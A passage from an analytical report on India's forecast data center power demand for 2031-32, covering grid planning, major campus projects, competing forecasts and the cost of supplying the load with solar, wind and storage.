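| 5.6 GW | 20.7 GW | 409 GW |
| None | 26.3 GW | 414 GW |

If the data centers draw only 60% of their maximum at peak demand, the last three cases leave out between 8 and 16 GW of load. In the CEA's base case, peak demand grows by about 20 GW a year, so even the largest omission would mean new capacity is needed little more than a year earlier.

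A planner could also make the opposite mistake and count the load twice. The word "additional" in Naik's reply could lead people to add 26.3 GW to 388 GW. If the review already includes 13.6 GW of data center demand, the resulting 414 GW is too high by that amount. The 21st survey carries a similar risk because past sales to businesses include sales to data centers. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a list of data center projects counts some of the growth twice.

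Any demand omitted from the CEA's plan would reduce its spare capacity. The planning reserve margin is the percentage by which dependable capacity exceeds peak demand. According to Power Peak Digest's *India formalises long-term resource adequacy framework for power sector*, the CEA expects a margin of 13 to 14% outside solar hours in 2035-36. An omitted 12.7 GW would reduce that margin by about 3 percentage points, and an omitted 26.3 GW by about 6. The plan would still have spare capacity that year, but the CEA's main scenario projects a negative margin outside solar hours from 2026-27 to 2028-29.

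Distribution companies also use the national plan to decide how much capacity to contract. Each must show contracts for all of its required capacity in the coming year and at least 90% in the year after, Power Peak Digest reports. A company whose forecast leaves out a planned campus could meet these rules and still be short of power when the campus opens. Annual reviews of the plan let the CEA correct the forecast several times before 2031-32.

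### How uncertain is total demand?

The forecast for the rest of the country could be wrong by as much as the whole data center load. The CEA allowed for this with a low-growth case, in which demand reaches each level one year later than in the base case. Peak demand in 2035-36 is then 446 GW instead of 459 GW, and the electricity requirement is 3,215 TWh instead of 3,365 TWh. The lower figures are the base-case values for 2034-35 that Naik gave the Rajya Sabha, according to T&D India.

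In the low-growth case, demand reaches the base-case level a year later, so the 2031-32 peak is 364 GW, the base-case figure S&P Global reports for 2030-31. That is 24 GW below the 388 GW forecast. If the CEA had left out every data center and all other demand followed the low-growth case, adding the full 26.3 GW would bring the peak to about 390 GW, and the two errors would almost cancel out. Planners can't rely on this, because a data center in Visakhapatnam needs power there even if demand turns out lower in Delhi.

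The CEA added the low-growth case after peak demand in 2025-26 reached only 245 GW, compared with its forecast of 270 GW. The shortfall of about 25 GW was nearly as large as the data center load that the government expects by 2031-32.

Total electricity use barely changed that year. Sood and Alam (2026), in *India's power and renewables market*, report that it fell by 0.3%, from 1,695 to about 1,690 TWh, which was the first annual fall since the pandemic. They attribute the fall to a mild summer and an early monsoon, which reduced the need for cooling. The Ministry of Power's later figure of 1,707.5 TWh would make it a small rise instead. Either way, growth was far below the review's average of 6.41% a year. Electricity use now has to grow by about 7% a year to reach 3,365 TWh in 2035-36.

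If the weather was the main cause, the weak year is little evidence of the long-term trend. Demand recovered in 2026, reaching a record 270.8 GW in May, 10% above the previous year's peak, and the rating agency ICRA described the recovery in 2026-27 as strong. But the record was 18 GW below the 289 GW forecast for the year. It was almost exactly the 270 GW that the CEA had forecast for 2025-26, so peak demand is about a year behind the forecast, as in the low-growth case.

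Private forecasters may expect India's electricity use to grow much more slowly than the CEA does. Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to use 7% of India's electricity in 2040, according to The Indian Express. If 191 TWh is 7%, the total is about 2,700 TWh, roughly what the CEA's review implies for 2031-32, more than eight years earlier. The 7% is rounded and Wood Mackenzie may define total demand differently, but neither probably explains a gap that large. Steady growth to 2,700 TWh would put India's electricity use at about 2,100 TWh in 2031-32. The 26.3 GW of data centers, running at a 60% load factor, would then use between 6 and 7% of the country's electricity instead of 5%.

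## Which projects lie behind the figure, and how many will be built?

Companies and state governments have announced many of the large projects that are probably included in the 26.3 GW forecast. Several are campuses of 1 GW or more, and developers are running or building only small parts of them so far. India's data centers will probably have a maximum load of 10 to 17 GW in 2031-32, about 40 to 65% of the official figure.

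### The largest projects

Most of the sizes and sums in the table come from the Asia Clean Energy Forum slides of June 2026. The AirTrunk campus appears in Financial Express' *Why Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh are poised to power India’s multibillion-dollar data-centre boom* (2026), and the Odisha plan in Business Standard.

| Developer | Place | Planned size | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
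| Google, with Adani and Airtel | Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | 1 GW | $15 billion, 2026-2030 | Under construction; first phase due in 2028 |
| Reliance | Jamnagar, Gujarat | Up to 3 GW | $110 billion plan | 120 MW due in late 2026; 168 MW for Meta due by mid-2028 |
| AirTrunk | Raigad, Maharashtra | 3 GW | Not given | Announced |
| Uttar Pradesh government | Greater Noida | 1.2 GW | Not given | Announced |
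| Microsoft | Hyderabad, Telangana | Not given | $17.5 billion, 2026-2029 | New cloud region due in mid-2026 |
| Amazon | Hyderabad and other sites | Not given | $35 billion by 2030 | Expanding |
| L&T and NVIDIA | Chennai, Mumbai | "GW-scalable" | Not given | 70 MW complete |
| HCLTech and Sarvam AI | Odisha | Not given | $1.5 billion | Memorandum signed in July 2026 |

The four projects with a stated size total 8.2 GW, a little under a third of the official figure. Reports on them give opening dates for only about 1.3 GW of that.

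Google's campus in Visakhapatnam is the most advanced of the gigawatt projects. Google engineers first visited the city in late 2024, and the company announced the project in October 2025 and broke ground in April 2026, according to Mint's *Inside Google’s Vizag data centre* (2026). The state government has allocated 601 acres. AdaniConneX, an Adani Group data center company, and Nxtra, owned by the telecom company Airtel, are leading construction, according to Jacob's *Google begins work on $15 bn AI hub in Vizag* (2026).

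Alexander Smith, who heads Google's infrastructure work in the region, expects the first phase to start operating in late 2028 and the rest within five years, according to Rediff's *Google's Vizag AI Hub* (2026). Five years from his August interview is August 2031, so an eight-month delay would push the last phase beyond 2031-32. He said the first building is often the slowest and that the pace of the others depends on what Google learns from it. Residents have resisted the project because they fear it will harm the environment, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). On 24 August the state's high court refused to stop construction but told the state government to produce the project's paperwork.

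Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns the Jio mobile network, has the largest plan at a single site, near Jamnagar, which could grow to 3 GW. Reliance expected to open 120 MW in the second half of 2026. In June it agreed to build 168 MW for Meta within two years, with an option to expand, according to Business Standard's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). These two dated parts total 288 MW, less than a tenth of the full plan. Grid planners expect a very large load in the area, and minutes published by the Central Electricity Authority mention a network scheme for about 3.6 GW there. The minutes do not name the customers, and Jamnagar also has heavy industry, so some of that load may not be for data centers.

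The Adani Group has committed $100 billion over a decade to AI, energy and digital infrastructure, so some of that money will go to power supply. The commitment includes the Visakhapatnam campus, and adding Adani's plans to Google's would therefore count the same gigawatt twice.

Microsoft and Amazon have announced their spending but not their planned capacity, which can be roughly estimated from Google's budget of $15 billion for 1 GW. At that rate, Microsoft's $17.5 billion would pay for about 1.2 GW, and the $7 billion that Amazon has assigned to its Hyderabad region would pay for about 0.5 GW. HCLTech and Sarvam AI's plan would come to about 100 MW. These estimates are rough because Google's budget also covers subsea cables and companies differ in how much they spend on chips. Business Standard gives Microsoft's commitment as $3 billion, which is probably an earlier pledge.

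### What is running and what is under construction

Knight Frank, a property consultancy, and CERA, an energy research group, both sort the national pipeline by stage. Knight Frank's June 2026 count appears in Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (2026), and CERA's appears in S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026), published in October.

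| Stage | Knight Frank, June 2026 | CERA, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.6 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Under construction | 0.32 GW | Not listed separately |
| Committed | 2.92 GW | 5 GW |
| Announced or at an early stage | 5.41 GW | 6 to 7 GW |
| Total | 10.3 GW | 12.6 to 13.6 GW |

If developers built everything in CERA's count, India would have about half of the forecast 26.3 GW. The gap is smaller if the consultancies measure IT capacity, as the industry usually does. Using the earlier ratio of 1.4 to account for cooling and losses, CERA's 11 to 12 GW of planned capacity would need 15 to 17 GW from the grid. That is close to the 17 GW of connection applications that JM Financial reported. The remaining 9.3 GW of the official figure may consist largely of projects too vague for the consultancies to list.

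Knight Frank's figure of 0.32 GW under construction is much lower than other counts. It dates from two months after Google broke ground on a 1 GW campus, so it probably covers only the buildings that contractors were then putting up. Kang and Chauhan, writing for S&P Global in 2025, put capacity under construction at 1.4 GW. Maharashtra reported in 2026 that 28 of its 44 large projects were under construction. Those 28 account for 47% of the planned investment, which would be about 11 GW if capacity is proportional to investment. The state most likely counts a whole project as soon as any work begins.

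Recent growth in operating capacity looks slow. The IT ministry put it at about 1,500 MW for 2025 and 1,575 MW for August 2026, a rise of 5%. But the government may not have updated the number, since a later Financial Express article dates the same 1,575 MW to 2025.

### Where the projects are

Mumbai and neighboring Navi Mumbai had 790 MW of data center capacity in early 2026, more than half of India's total, followed by Chennai with 305 MW, Bengaluru with 182 MW, Hyderabad with 152 MW and the Delhi region with 76 MW, according to TelecomTalk's *Data Centre Capacity in India Crosses 1,500 MW* (2026).

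Planned capacity is also concentrated in a few cities. Mumbai has 3.75 GW of Knight Frank's 8.33 GW pipeline and Hyderabad has 1.93 GW, together about two thirds of the total. In the third quarter, Knight Frank counted 80 planned facilities, 27 of them above 100 MW, and the two cities still had 61.3% of that pipeline, according to Voltgrid News' *India Data Center Pipeline Rises 14.3% to 80 Facilities, Mumbai 42.5%* (2026). By contrast, 17 of the 22 sites on the government's February 2025 list were in Chennai.

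CERA projects that the four largest states' share of data center demand will fall from nearly 90% in 2025 to 66% by 2035, as Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat and Andhra Pradesh add large amounts of capacity. Uttar Pradesh approved a policy in July 2026 that aims to add 2 GW.

### Why companies build in India

India accounts for about 20% of the world's data consumption but has less than 5% of its data center infrastructure, according to the consultancy Deloitte, whose forecast appears in Financial Express' *India’s data centre power demand to jump 6x by 2030* (2026). More than a billion people in India use the internet, and the national payment system UPI processes around 22 billion transactions a month.

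Indian law requires some of this data to stay in the country. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required companies to store all payment data in India. Kang and Chauhan also cite the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Such rules help explain why Mumbai, where banks are concentrated, has many ordinary data centers, but they explain less of the demand for AI campuses. Meta, for example, will use its Jamnagar building for its global operations.

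Kang and Chauhan estimate that electricity makes up about 65% of a data center's operating expenses. A discount on power can therefore decide where a company builds. Maharashtra charges data centers the industrial tariff instead of the commercial one, which cuts the price by about 40%. Karnataka offers the industrial tariff to data centers that get at least 30% of their power from renewable sources. States also subsidize land and buildings, and many waive the duty on electricity.

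Fast approvals matter too. Smith told Mint that Google could apply for land, power and related clearances together through a single process, and that no country approves data centers faster than India. CERA ranks Telangana's policies as the most attractive overall. Tamil Nadu scores lower than several competitors but still has a strong pipeline of projects, which suggests that subsea cables and existing customers matter as much as subsidies.

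The central government has treated data centers as infrastructure since 2022 to help developers raise money. It also subsidizes demand through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion and pays for AI processors that Indian users can rent for as little as $1.36 an hour.

A foreign company that runs servers in India risks owing Indian tax on part of the profit it earns from customers elsewhere. The tax holiday in the 2026-27 budget removes this risk for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centers in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profit on those sales remains taxable. The holiday encourages companies to use India as a base for serving other countries. Demand from those countries could grow much faster than the Indian market, but India could also lose it more easily, because a company that serves customers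 worldwide can build elsewhere.

### How fast would India have to build?

To meet the power secretary's forecast, capacity would have to grow about 59% a year, which would double it every 18 months. From 2020 to 2025 it grew 32% a year, a rate that doubles capacity every two and a half years. The secretary spoke in October 2026, only five and a half years before fiscal year 2031-32 ends, so capacity would have to grow closer to 66% a year to meet the forecast on time.

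Percentage growth rates understate how hard the forecast would be to meet. India added about 1.1 GW in the five years to 2025, or 0.23 GW a year. To reach 26.3 GW, it would now have to add 4.4 GW a year, about 20 times as much. If capacity grew at a steady 59% a year, it would reach only 4 GW in October 2028 and 16 GW in October 2031. Developers would then have to open almost 10 GW in the final year, more than Knight Frank's entire June pipeline.

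The projects in the government's first count look likely to miss their interim date of March 2028. The February 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha implied that India would have about 4.4 GW of data center capacity by then, including what was already running at the time of the reply. India had 1.6 GW running in August 2026, so developers would have to open another 2.8 GW in 19 months to reach that total. Google's first phase will open after March 2028, and Knight Frank found only 0.32 GW under construction in June.

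### What other forecasters expect

Forecasts published in 2025 and 2026 are all well below the capacity needed to be on course for 26.3 GW by 2031-32, although most end in 2030. The government's September 2026 factsheet projects nearly 8 GW by 2030, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026).

| Forecaster | Published | Capacity by 2030 | Electricity per year |
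|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Chauhan, S&P Global | 2025 | More than 5 GW of IT capacity added to 1.4 GW | 57 TWh in 2030 |
| Deloitte | March 2026 | 8 to 10 GW | 40 to 45 TWh in 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | July 2026 | 12 GW, including 6.5 GW for AI | 191 TWh in 2040 |
| Government factsheet | September 2026 | Nearly 8 GW | Not given |

These are not four independent estimates of one quantity. In October Financial Express attributed a forecast of 57 TWh by 2029-30 to Deloitte, but S&P Global had published the same number a year earlier, so both are probably the same forecast. Deloitte's March report says data centers could add 2 to 3 GW of peak demand in each of six states by 2030. Together that would be 12 to 18 GW, more than Deloitte's forecast for the whole country. Deloitte may instead mean that any one of the states could add that much.

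The definitions of capacity differ as well. Kang and Chauhan count IT capacity. Wood Mackenzie's 2025 figure of 2.2 GW is about 1.4 times the IT ministry's, and cooling and losses would account for roughly that difference. Wood Mackenzie's 12 GW figure for 2030 is therefore probably total power and comparable with the government's 26.3 GW.

Only Wood Mackenzie's forecast extends past 2031-32. If data centers continue to use a little over half of their capacity on average, the 191 TWh it forecasts for 2040 would require about 42 GW of capacity. Capacity growth would then slow from 40% a year before 2030 to about 13% a year afterwards. Capacity at the end of 2031 would be 13.6 GW with 13% growth, or 16.8 GW if the 40% rate lasted one more year.

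The electricity forecasts support the same conclusion. The forecast use of 57 TWh in a year corresponds to a maximum load of about 11 GW at a 60% load factor. At the same load factor, data centers with a maximum load of 26.3 GW would use 138 TWh, which is 2.4 times as much, only two years later.

### Why project counts run high

Maharashtra's figures show most clearly the gap between proposals and expected load. In April 2026 the state reported 44 projects with 23.8 GW of combined IT capacity. It had matched 31.9 GW to specific plots of land, a figure that may cover the same projects with cooling and losses included. A month earlier its chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, had said data centers would require more than 4.5 GW over the next five years. The state thus seems to expect about a fifth of the proposed capacity to need power by 2031.

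Maharashtra's list alone includes nearly as much IT capacity as the 26.3 GW the Ministry of Power counted in 11 states, so the ministry can't have added up every proposal the states hold. It probably included only the capacity due by 2031-32, or only projects past a certain stage. Its figure should therefore be more reliable than the states' lists.

A count of proposed data centers can include the same demand more than once, even if it lists each site only once. Kang and Chauhan expect leased facilities to supply more than 95% of India's new capacity over five years. A cloud company that wants 200 MW may ask several developers for offers, and each developer may then propose a campus and apply for power. The company will lease only one campus. If the other developers find no tenants, they will delay or abandon their sites.

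Some proposals are speculative from the beginning. A developer with land, a state offer letter and a grid connection has something valuable to sell, even without a customer for the data center. Three of Maharashtra's 44 projects, worth Rs 66,200 crore, had no formal application when the state listed them.

Building in phases can also leave a campus far smaller than announced. L&T and NVIDIA have completed 70 MW of a project they say could grow to gigawatts. Reliance could stop at any size between 288 MW and 3 GW, depending on how many customers sign up after Meta.

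Operators keep a margin of contracted power for hot days and equipment failures, even when a campus is full. Several states let data centers connect to two separate grid supplies for reliability, and a planner who added both connections together would count the site twice.

### A precedent at Kandla

India has already planned a transmission scheme for a large new industrial load that did not appear. In August 2024 the National Committee on Transmission, which reviews plans for the interstate network, recommended a scheme to bring 3 GW to planned green hydrogen and ammonia factories in the Kandla area of Gujarat. Companies had applied for General Network Access (GNA), the right to draw power from the interstate network or feed power into it.

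The Ministry of Power notified the scheme the same month, and the winning bidder received a letter of intent in February 2025. The transfer of the project company to the bidder then stalled, and the bidder declined to extend its offer. When the committee reviewed the scheme again in 2026, the companies had withdrawn their applications and the area had no committed load, according to minutes published by the Central Electricity Authority. The Central Transmission Utility had received one new application, for 500 MW, on 4 July. The committee recommended that the ministry cancel the scheme and that planners start again once there was firm demand.

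In June 2025, ICRA expected electric vehicles, data centers and green hydrogen together to provide a quarter of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 (*Electric vehicles, data centres and green hydrogen to support electricity demand growth*, 2025).

The case weakens the assumption that the 17 GW of data center applications is a safe minimum, because the hydrogen companies had also applied and were able to leave. But data center projects are unlikely to fail on the same scale. Green hydrogen producers still need to find buyers who will pay more than the price of hydrogen made from natural gas, while data centers already have paying customers, and companies such as Google and Meta are building for their own use. A planned data center is more likely to open late or at a smaller size than to be canceled.

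The Kandla scheme also shows that planners can correct a mistake cheaply if they find it early. The government could cancel the scheme before anyone built the lines because the bidder had not taken over the project company.

### What could make the figure too low

Webindia123 reported that Prasad, the head of the Central Electricity Authority, allowed for slightly more than 26 GW in October. JM Financial expected the number to grow as developers proposed more projects.

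Today's pipeline does not set a limit for 2031-32, because companies still have time to announce and build more data centers. Reliance has promised Meta 168 MW within two years, and Google expects its first phase to take about two and a half years from groundbreaking, so a project announced in 2029 could open before March 2032. CERA counts 11 to 12 GW of announcements in 2025-26 alone. If companies kept announcing projects at that rate for three more years, they could complete well under half of them and still reach 26 GW.

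Existing projects may also grow. Smith's five-year schedule for Visakhapatnam assumes no expansion, but Google Cloud's chief executive told Mint that the company would consider more Indian data centers as demand grows. In December, Google and the state government announced plans for AI hardware assembly in Visakhapatnam, according to The New Indian Express's *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). That would fit a company that expects to keep building in the region.

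Private forecasts have also risen, and the current ones could again prove too low. In 2025, S&P Global's analysts expected a little over 5 GW of new capacity by 2030. By October 2026, its researchers counted 5 GW as already committed and another 6 to 7 GW in the pipeline.

Power supply may be the main obstacle to faster growth. Wood Mackenzie says reliable power has overtaken land as the industry's main constraint, according to IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026). Deloitte warns that developers are building data centers faster than India is adding power plants and preparing its grids.

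### A likely range for 2031-32

Three calculations support a range of 10 to 17 GW. The government's factsheet gives nearly 8 GW for 2030, and one more year of growth at 32% would bring that to about 10.5 GW. Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies 14 to 17 GW at the end of 2031. As a rough check, if Maharashtra's 4.5 GW is about 45% of national growth, which is Mumbai's share of Knight Frank's pipeline, India would add 10 GW by early 2031.

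The upper end could be too low if the figures from the government's factsheet and the consultancies cover only IT capacity, or if the tax holiday attracts many more large campuses. Even the lower end assumes that developers complete most of the committed projects and a substantial share of the early-stage ones, which would require much faster construction than India has managed so far.

At a load factor of 50 to 65%, data centers with a maximum load of 10 to 17 GW would use about 45 to 95 TWh a year, or 1.6 to 3.6% of the estimated national electricity requirement. The NITI Aayog member's forecast of up to 2% would therefore be plausible if developers build only enough data centers to reach the lower part of this range.

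## Can renewable energy supply most of it?

Renewable plants could supply more than half of the electricity that India's data centers use in 2031-32, but they are unlikely to supply nearly all of it around the clock. India is adding solar capacity fast enough to match the data centers' yearly consumption. But it has far less storage than it would need to supply that power at night, when coal plants now produce about three quarters of the country's electricity.

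### What the ministry's claim could mean

The Ministry of Power expects the 26.3 GW load to "be primarily met through renewable energy capacity", according to S&P Global's account of the July reply. How hard that is depends on whether it refers to national capacity, yearly purchases or supply in every hour.

Officials usually cite national capacity. Mayank Tewari, a senior official in the renewable energy ministry, said in October that India's growing capacity could support the data centers' demand, according to Webindia123's *India's growing clean energy capacity can support data centre expansion* (2026). The next day, CEA chairperson Prasad told the news agency ANI that renewable capacity had reached 308 GW and would reach about 500 GW by 2030 and 800 GW by 2035-36, according to a report on Webindia123. His figures probably include nuclear plants, since the government put all non-fossil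 capacity at 300.5 GW in July.

The claim holds easily by this measure. India added a record 50.9 GW of renewable capacity in 2025-26, not counting large dams, up from 34.1 GW the year before, according to the Ministry of Power. That much new capacity would generate nearly 100 TWh a year if it ran at an average of 22% of its maximum output. The full 26.3 GW of data centers would use 138 TWh a year at a 60% load factor or 184 TWh at 80%. Plants added over less than two years at the 2025-26 pace could generate that much annually.

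But other customers need those plants too, and the CEA expects coal generation to grow alongside renewable generation. Coal plants now produce roughly 1,200 TWh a year, and Down To Earth reports that the CEA's plan has them producing 1,819 TWh in 2035-36. Coal would therefore supply about a third of the growth in generation. These national totals don't show whether a new data center runs on power from the new solar plants or from the added coal generation.

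Companies more often promise annual matching, which means buying as much renewable electricity in a year as they use. Hourly matching is much stricter, because clean supply has to equal consumption in every hour, including at night. TransitionZero's *Modelling 24/7 Carbon Free Electricity in India* (2025) points out that under annual matching, fossil-fuel plants fill the gap whenever clean supply falls short.

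### Solar and storage for 1 GW

A data center that draws a constant 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. A good Indian solar farm runs at about 25% of its capacity on average, so 1 GW of panels produces 6 GWh a day and 4 GW produces the full 24 GWh. If the panels can power the data center directly for nine hours a day, batteries or pumped storage must supply 15 GWh over the other 15 hours.

Battery losses and aging raise both numbers. Batteries return about 85% of the electricity that goes into them, so delivering 15 GWh takes 17.6 GWh of charging, and the solar farm has to grow to 4.4 GW. If operators use only 90% of a battery's rated capacity to slow its aging, they need almost 17 GWh of batteries. In *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), the energy research group Ember reached a similar result for Las Vegas: 5 kilowatts of panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries provide a steady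 1 kilowatt on an average day.

Solar is harder to rely on over a full year than on an average day, because several cloudy days in a row empty the batteries. A developer can avoid that only by building extra panels and batteries that sit unused for most of the year. In Ember's model, 6 GW of panels and the same 17 GWh of batteries supply 97% of a constant 1 GW in Las Vegas over a full year. In cloudy Birmingham, solar and batteries supply only 62%.

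"Primarily" may only mean more than half, which would be much cheaper to supply. On an average day, 2 GW of solar produces 12 GWh, half of what the 1 GW data center uses. The data center can use about 9 GWh of this as the panels produce it, so only about 3 GWh has to be stored.

### Scaling up to 26.3 GW

The table applies the same ratios, before losses, to the official forecast of 26.3 GW and to 10 GW and 17 GW, the low and high ends of the more likely range for 2031-32.

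| Data center load | Average draw | Solar | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, constant | 1 GW | 4 GW | 15 GWh |
| 26.3 GW at 80% load factor | 21.0 GW | 84 GW | 316 GWh |
| 26.3 GW at 60% | 15.8 GW | 63 GW | 237 GWh |
| 17 GW at 65% | 11.1 GW | 44 GW | 166 GWh |
| 10 GW at 50% | 5.0 GW | 20 GW | 75 GWh |

The 17 GW case also has some official support. In August the government cited a CEA estimate that data centers would need up to 17 GW by 2031-32, ETV Bharat reported. JM Financial had counted the same amount in connection applications.

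The CEA's plan for 2035-36 includes 509 GW of solar, 80 GW of batteries that hold 321 GWh, and 94 GW of pumped storage that holds 567 GWh. Pumped storage plants pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines later. In the 80% case, data centers would need 17% of the planned solar capacity and 36% of the planned storage, which is nearly as much energy as all the batteries would hold.

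The storage share is so high because the CEA plans little storage relative to the country's electricity use. The planned 888 GWh is less than a tenth of the 9,200 GWh that India would use on an average day in 2035-36, while more than 60% of the data center's electricity in the worked example passes through storage. The CEA can manage with far less because coal plants would still generate half of the country's electricity.

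The assumed solar output is also slightly high. The CEA expects 509 GW of panels to generate 984 TWh a year, an average of 22% of capacity, perhaps because the total includes rooftop systems. At 22%, the 80% case needs about 95 GW of solar instead of 84 GW.

Timing is a bigger problem for storage than for solar. India had 164.6 GW of solar capacity in July 2026, and the CEA expects the country to add 30 to 40 GW a year, so building 84 GW would take two to three years. Down To Earth's *Decoding India's record 256 GW power peak* reported 28.7 GWh of energy storage systems and 78.7 GWh of pumped storage under construction in spring 2026. Together they would hold about a third of the 316 GWh, and the rest of the grid needs them too.

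Prasad said in October that "storage is not an issue", and falling prices support his view. The monthly rent for battery capacity in Indian auctions fell 86% in three years. But India imports 75 to 80% of its lithium-ion cells, which make up about 80% of the cost of a battery system, according to Power Line. Supplying half of the data centers' electricity from solar would take about 42 GW of panels and 63 GWh of storage in the 80% case, which India could plausibly build by 2032.

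### What wind changes

Wind turbines also produce at night, so they reduce the need for storage. If the wind blew evenly day and night, a 1 GW data center that got half of its electricity from wind and half from solar would need 2 GW of solar, about 2.1 GW of wind and 7.5 GWh of storage. Solar alone would require twice as much storage. Meeting 26.3 GW of demand at an 80% load factor with the same mix would take 42 GW of solar, 45 GW of wind and 158 GWh of storage.

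India is unlikely to have that much wind power to spare. It had 58 GW of wind capacity in July 2026 and added 6.05 GW in 2025-26, its best year so far, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Energy Journey* (2026). At that pace, it would add about 34 GW by March 2032 to serve all customers, not only data centers.

Wind power also varies widely. On 25 April 2026, during a heatwave, wind provided about 3% of India's power for most of the day and 1% during solar hours. In July, when combined wind and solar output reached a record, wind plants produced 28.7 GW. A data center that relied on wind in July would need another source in April, and batteries that store a few hours of power can't cover a gap of weeks.

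A developer can also build extra plants instead of storage. Kuldeep Jain, founder of the renewable power company CleanMax, estimates that supplying 75% of a 1 GW AI data center's power takes 3 GW of solar, 3 GW of wind and 3 GWh of storage (Usmani, 2026, *Renewable energy demand could rise as data centres surge in India*, Bloomberg). Those plants would generate about 35 GWh on an average day, well above the data center's 24 GWh, so the owner would have to sell or waste the surplus. Jain sells power from such plants, so he has a reason to estimate high. He puts the cost at Rs 40,000 crore, or $4 billion to $5 billion. That is about 30% of Google's budget for its 1 GW campus in Visakhapatnam, so cost alone would not stop a large technology company.

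### What the last hours cost

Most studies find that clean supply is affordable up to about 70 or 80% of hourly demand, but that costs rise steeply beyond that. TransitionZero modeled India's 2030 grid hour by hour, with buyers who account for 5% of demand matching their use to clean supply. Matching 70% of their use in each hour cost 35% less than matching 100% of it over the year. Going from 80% to 100% hourly matching required far more equipment, and at 100% the buyers had to contract for clean capacity ten times their peak load.

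Developers have offered round-the-clock renewable power at a low price. The Solar Energy Corporation of India, a government company that buys renewable power for resale, sought 1,000 MW of it in 2026 and got bids of Rs 5.25 to 5.26 per kilowatt-hour. Winning bidders must supply at least 90% of the contracted capacity in six peak hours that the buyer picks, 70% in other non-solar hours and 50 to 60% in solar hours, according to Down To Earth's *Solar and storage can supply round the clock power*. They pay a penalty of 1.5 times the tariff for any shortfall in a 15-minute period.

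With nine solar hours a day, those minimums add up to about 70% of what a constant 1 GW load would use. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that 3 GW of solar and 12 GWh of storage in Rajasthan could meet the contract for Rs 5.15 per kilowatt-hour. Coal contracts signed in 2025 started at Rs 5.38 to 6.30. Solar with storage is therefore already cheaper than new coal for most of a data center's demand, but the data center would still have to buy the remaining 30% elsewhere.

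That remainder is expensive. *Behind Cheap Storage Bids Is an Expensive Leftover* (Vijay and Tongia, 2026), a preliminary study for the think tank CSEP, started with a simple model of flat demand and identical sunny days, then made it more realistic one step at a time.

| Condition added to the model | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Flat demand, identical solar output every day | Rs 3.74 |
| Battery losses | Rs 4.21 |
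| Limit on how far batteries discharge | Rs 4.39 |
| Maintenance | Rs 5.17 |
| Battery aging | Rs 5.75 |
| Day-to-day variation in sunshine | Rs 7.50 |
| India's actual pattern of demand | Rs 8.30 |
| India's actual national solar output | Rs 9.07 |

A data center's demand is nearly flat, so the Rs 7.50 price is the closest match. The worked example leaves out uneven sunshine, which accounts for the largest single increase, Rs 1.75. Vijay and Tongia advise readers to focus more on the changes between steps than on any one price. The Berkeley study priced a contract that lets developers supply less than the full load, so the two results do not conflict.

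In a similar estimate, renewable developers told CEEW, an Indian research institute, that they could supply up to about 80% of a data center's power from solar and wind farms spread over several regions and backed by batteries. The International Institute for Sustainable Development expects firm renewable power to cost no more than power from new thermal plants by 2030 (*Firm and Dispatchable Renewable Energy Could Reach Cost Parity*, 2025).

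### What powers the grid now

Coal supplied 69.5% of India's electricity from April to June 2026. When demand outside solar hours peaked, coal plants produced 188.8 GW of the 251.4 GW total, or 75%. Solar supplied 9.4% of India's electricity in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar-plus-storage could meet 90% of India's power demand*.

Solar supply changes a great deal within a day. On 25 April 2026 solar output reached 80.8 GW, a third of national supply, and coal's share fell to 57%. Solar output had stopped by the night peak, when the grid was 4.2 GW short of demand. The shortage had been 5.4 GW the night before. These shortages do not prove that India has too few power plants, because between 16 and 20 GW of coal capacity was out of use on each of those days, more than three times the shortage. Still, a new constant load would add to demand at the night peak, when the grid has little to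 spare.

Renewable output is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026 it rose by about 33 TWh from a year earlier, more than half of the 56 TWh rise in total generation, according to S&P Global (2026). But in April to June, when heatwaves raised demand by 13.2%, coal output rose by about 28 TWh, compared with about 20 TWh for renewables. Coal plants had spare capacity and could respond to the heat, which solar farms can't do after sunset.

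At the same time, the grid cannot use all of its solar and wind power. Curtailment, when the grid operator orders plants to produce less than they could, reached 557 GWh in April to June, up from 234 GWh a year earlier. S&P Global puts this at 1.29% of wind and solar output, which implies total output of about 43 TWh. That is less than half of the quarter's renewable generation, so the count may leave out many plants.

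One cause is full transmission lines. Another is that coal plants can't easily run below 55% of their capacity. If operators shut a coal plant down at noon, it may not be ready for the evening, so they keep it running and turn down solar farms instead. Down To Earth estimates that lowering the minimum to 40% would make room for 34 GW more renewable power in the middle of the day. Data centers would help a little by using some of the midday surplus, but they would add the same load at night.

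Curtailment makes buyers more cautious. In the first half of 2026, auctions awarded 12.1 GW of renewable capacity, 12.3% less than a year earlier. The government aims to invite bids for 50 GW a year. Fewer awards now will mean fewer plants opening toward the end of the decade, when the largest data center campuses are due to fill up.

### How a data center buys clean power

A data center that buys its power from the local distribution company gets the grid's mix, which is mostly coal. It has several ways to claim a larger share of renewable energy.

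Under open access, a large customer buys power from a supplier other than its distribution company and pays to use the lines in between. Financial Express reported that solar capacity under open access reached 36 GW in mid-2026, with Karnataka holding the largest share at 21%. A buyer also pays surcharges that differ by state and often change, so the delivered power may not be cheap even when the solar tariff is low. The central government waives interstate line charges for solar and wind plants, but it is reducing the waiver each year, and plants that open after June 2028 will get no waiver.

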